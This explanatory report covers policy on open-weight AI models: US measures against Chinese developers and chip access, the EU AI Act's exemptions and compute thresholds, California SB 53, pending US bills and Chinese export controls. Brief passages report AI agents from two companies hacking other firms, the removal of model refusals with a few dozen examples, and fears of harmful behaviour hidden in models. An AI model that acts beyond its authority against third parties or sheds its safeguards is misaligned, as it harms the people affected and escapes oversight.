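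One early sign of this is that Z.ai missed its planned November release date for its next large model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. But GLM-5.5 was meant to have about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.3, and large projects often run late for other reasons. Z.ai meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and said it performed as well as models three or four times its size.

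### Whom a ban would reach

Amodei's main objection to a ban on use by American businesses is that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". An airline or a bank would delete its copy of Kimi K3 to avoid a fine, but a criminal group that already intends to break into computers has no reason to, and it can download the weights from a site outside the United States. The ban would also take away models that companies use for defence, such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in this way.

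A ban could serve purposes that have little to do with criminals who already have the weights. Some officials fear that Chinese developers could hide harmful behaviour in their models, which running the models on American servers would not remove. Others fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. A ban might also discourage distillation by reducing developers' revenue from American customers.

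| Measure | Whom it would bind | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies that supply the listed developer | Access to American chips, software and services |
| Sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer | Payments, such as fees for hosting Kimi K3 |
| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Which models go into products sold to the government |
| Host liability | American hosting providers | How carefully they test models and check customers |
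| Disclosure rules | Companies that use Chinese models | Public pressure to stop using them |

The Entity List is an awkward tool here because it mainly controls exports, and a downloaded model is an import. Axios nevertheless reports that a listing would in effect cut off American access without a licence. A listing would probably affect future models most, since a developer without American chips and services would find it harder to train them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

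Of these measures, host liability would reduce misuse the most. Few criminals own the twenty data-centre chips needed to run a model as large as K3, so many would have to rent access. A host that had to pay for damage would have good reason to filter requests and close suspicious accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes broad export controls, also describes companies that provide access to models as well placed to act. But attackers could switch to a foreign host or a smaller model. The order the White House considered in 2025 also applied only to Chinese models, even though an equally capable American open model would be just as useful to a criminal. High liability could lead small hosts to drop open models.

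### US policy since August

The administration did not blacklist any Chinese AI developer over distillation in the months after the framework. Industry officials had expected no harsh measures before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, according to The Decoder. In October Sacks suggested that technical defences like Anthropic's could make government action less necessary. Bills in Congress would keep Chinese models out of government systems, but a federal website was using an Alibaba model in September to help people search proposed regulations.

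Some people wanted the government to support American alternatives instead. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that an American ban on open weights would leave the rest of the world to Chinese models. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that closed developers sell the right to distil their models, so that American open developers could legally do what Moonshot is accused of doing. Two American open models came out in October, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up.

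In November officials discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, and says it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The rule would affect Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Disclosing a model's origin would not tell customers whether anyone had tested it.

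The government acted more firmly on chips. Chinese companies cannot buy the most advanced American chips, but they had been renting them in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify who is using their computers. The rule also requires extra licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the campaign for the July letter, had resigned the week before. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

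The rule is close to what Amodei had asked for in July, and it could slow Chinese developers more than a ban on their existing models would. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Z.ai may have to postpone GLM-5.5 until 2027.

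## The EU AI Act and other laws on open models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers open models from any country. It excuses their developers from some documentation duties if the licence is open enough and the model is not one of the most powerful. California and China have their own rules, which treat published weights differently.

### Which duties the Act lifts

The Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The small models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, so they would probably fall outside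 the rules. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
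| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | No | No | Yes |

Developers of models released before that date, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that date, so the extension does not apply to it.

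The copyright duties still apply to open models because, according to Recital 104 of the Act, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether they respected copyright. For example, a novelist can't tell from a model's weights whether her book was in the training data.

"Systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 53, the exemption does not cover models that pose such a risk. Lawmakers justified the exemption by arguing that open models are already transparent, but transparency does not make a model less dangerous. GLM-5.3, for example, can write exploits even though anyone can inspect its weights.

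The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, including later deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and two new bans. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, one change gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising products that developers build on their own models. The office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

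### Three licences under the Commission's test

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may ask for credit or require others to pass on the same terms, as copyleft licences do.

| Licence | Main condition | How the guidelines treat it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Users must keep the credits and notices | Attribution is acceptable | Passes |
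| Llama | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Limits based on user numbers disqualify a licence | Fails |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models need an agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Separate commercial licences for specific uses disqualify a licence | Fails |

The Kimi K3 licence is the least clear case of the three, because the Commission's examples mention user numbers but not revenue. However, the guidelines also rule out models that are free for some users but require payment above a certain scale. Moonshot lets small companies use K3 for free, but the Act requires the same rights for everyone. Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8-Max would be ruled out for similar reasons.

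Safety conditions are harder to judge. The Commission accepts them if they are proportionate and apply to uses that pose a significant risk to the public. The guardrail clause in Nvidia's original Nemotron licence applied to every use, so it might not qualify. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not release GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2, so the newer model's status depends on the new terms.

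A developer can still make money from an exempt model by selling optional support, premium versions or extra tools, as long as the free model works without them. DeepSeek can sell access to an MIT-licensed model because customers can also download the model and run it elsewhere. The exemption is compatible with Red Hat's way of earning money from Linux, but not with Moonshot's plan to charge large hosts.

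### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For each token of training text, a model performs about six operations for every weight it uses, roughly two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model that uses 95 billion weights for each token performs about 570 billion operations per token and reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17.5 trillion tokens.

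The guidelines give this formula for models that use all their weights for every token. Many large open models use only a fraction of them for each token, so only that fraction counts towards the number of operations the model performs.

| Model | Weights used for each token | Training text needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion tokens |
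| The example above | 95 billion | 17.5 trillion tokens |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion tokens |
| Muse Glimmer | At most 30 billion | At least 56 trillion tokens |

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which puts it well over the threshold. It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 exceeds it. If Z.ai had used 30 trillion tokens, the formula would give 7.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold even though the model is skilled at hacking.

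The legal total can be higher than this formula suggests because it includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training examples, even those the developer throws away. When a developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so the operations from each version are added together. But a developer that distils a large model into a small one doesn't have to count the computing used to train the large one. Muse Glimmer's total therefore leaves out the computing used to train Muse Spark, though Muse Glimmer benefited from that training.

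### Why developers can contest the presumption

Before training starts, developers can estimate how much computing it will take, but they have no finished model to test. Computing is an imperfect measure of ability, however, because a badly trained model may use a lot of it and still perform poorly. The Act therefore lets developers argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced.

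A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can submit test results and other evidence with the notification, but it has the burden of proof and must meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. What counts as "most advanced" changes over time. Llama 3.1 was close to the best models in 2024, so Meta would have a much stronger argument now.

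A developer cannot avoid the classification by citing a model's safeguards. The European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, which the developer must manage. This makes particular sense for open models, because users can remove the safeguards.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. GLM-5.3's hacking skills would make it a plausible candidate if its training turned out to have used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

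### Who is responsible for a modified model

Someone who modifies another company's open model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. As a rule of thumb, the Commission says the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the model in the example, that would mean training on almost 6 trillion more tokens. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts would fall far below this threshold, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it.

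Removing a model's refusals also falls far short of the one-third threshold, since a few dozen examples can be enough. This is a weakness in the rule, because the Commission is trying to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing safeguards can change the risk with hardly any computing. A criminal would ignore the Act anyway, but a company that openly publishes a version without refusals could use the rule to argue that it has no duties under this part of the Act.

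The original developer should therefore plan for such changes. The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, including removing refusals.

Anyone who crosses the threshold has to document only their own changes and the data they used. But if the original model had systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for the modified version.

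### Developers outside Europe

The Act applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU as part of its business, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as supplying the model, and the developer is responsible rather than the site. A developer can avoid this responsibility by clearly excluding use and distribution in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the developer's duties.

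According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is about $3 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. Meta's maximum fine would be about $7 billion, based on its advertising revenue alone at its 2026 rate.

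The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money or staff in Europe. It could still order the model off the market, which would make European businesses reluctant to depend on it. But a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Its unit for evaluating models then had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the office.

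Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, work with outside testers and monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear how many publish open models.

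The best-known cases since then concern closed models. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a Commission spokesman said regulators could recall models in extreme cases. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that in October the AI Office was investigating both companies after their agents had hacked other firms. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked the companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to DoNews' *欧盟拟调查Anthropic与OpenAI AI安全事件* (2026).

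Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Zhang (2026) explains in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. At least some of the models involved were still in internal testing. Zhang regards this exclusion as a gap in a law written with finished products in mind.

### American laws and bills

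In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights instead of restricting them. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but did not rule them out for later models. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it. All the open models in this comparison that are good at hacking were released after that advice.

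California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Zhang notes that later training also counts towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. Z.ai would probably avoid these duties because its revenue is too low. Moonshot might too, since its recurring revenue was $300 million in June.

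SB 53 doesn't exempt open weights, but it doesn't require the state to approve a release. A developer can publish its report on the same day as the weights, which gives outsiders no time to object before downloads begin. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but this duty no longer matters for a model once its weights are public. Illinois's AI safety measure goes further by also covering development, according to Zhang, though its main disclosures still depend on deployment.

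Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them law. Transformer reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government could act, which matters a great deal for published weights:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A refusal could stop the weights from spreading, since nobody outside the company would have them yet.
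- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a dangerous model, but for an open one this would work only if it recognised the danger before the release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. The evaluators could find problems before a release. Liability could apply afterwards too, but courts might have to decide whether the harm came from the original model or from someone else's changes to it.

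### Chinese rules

China has regulated public AI services since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to people in China must pass a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers the content of answers, including politically forbidden material. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering a service to the public in China, so they regulate DeepSeek's chatbot more directly than its downloadable weights.

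In July 2026, analysts expected tighter rules on open weights (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). On 16 October, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any technology on the draft list.

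The draft is lenient towards open releases. It does not cover technology that is already public, so it would not affect GLM-5.3's published weights. A company would need a licence to open-source a restricted technology, but Xinhua reports that the licence would be automatic and almost immediate. Selling access through an app or paid interface would not count as exporting the model, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers generally would.

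An automatic licence gives officials a record of a release but little chance to examine its safety. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology could be stricter if officials apply it to general models that can write exploits as well as to specialised tools. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the ministries had not issued a final list by 22 October.

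### What a developer can still do after release

A developer can still meet the Act's paperwork duties after publishing a model's weights. It can update the documentation, correct the summary of training data and answer the Commission's questions. It can also test its own copy with new tools and warn the Commission if the model proves more dangerous than expected.

The safety duties are harder to meet after an open release because the developer can't monitor or replace copies that other people run. Guarding the weights against theft also no longer serves a purpose. Recital 112 of the Act states that compliance may be more difficult once a model is openly released, and that early notification is especially important for this reason.

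The dispute over unreleased models therefore matters more for open weights than for closed ones. If the Commission can act only once a model is on the market, it can still order a company to change or switch off a closed model the next day, but that would be too late for open weights, which others may already have downloaded. Early notification gives the Commission some warning, often before training begins, but the developer does not need the Commission's permission to publish.
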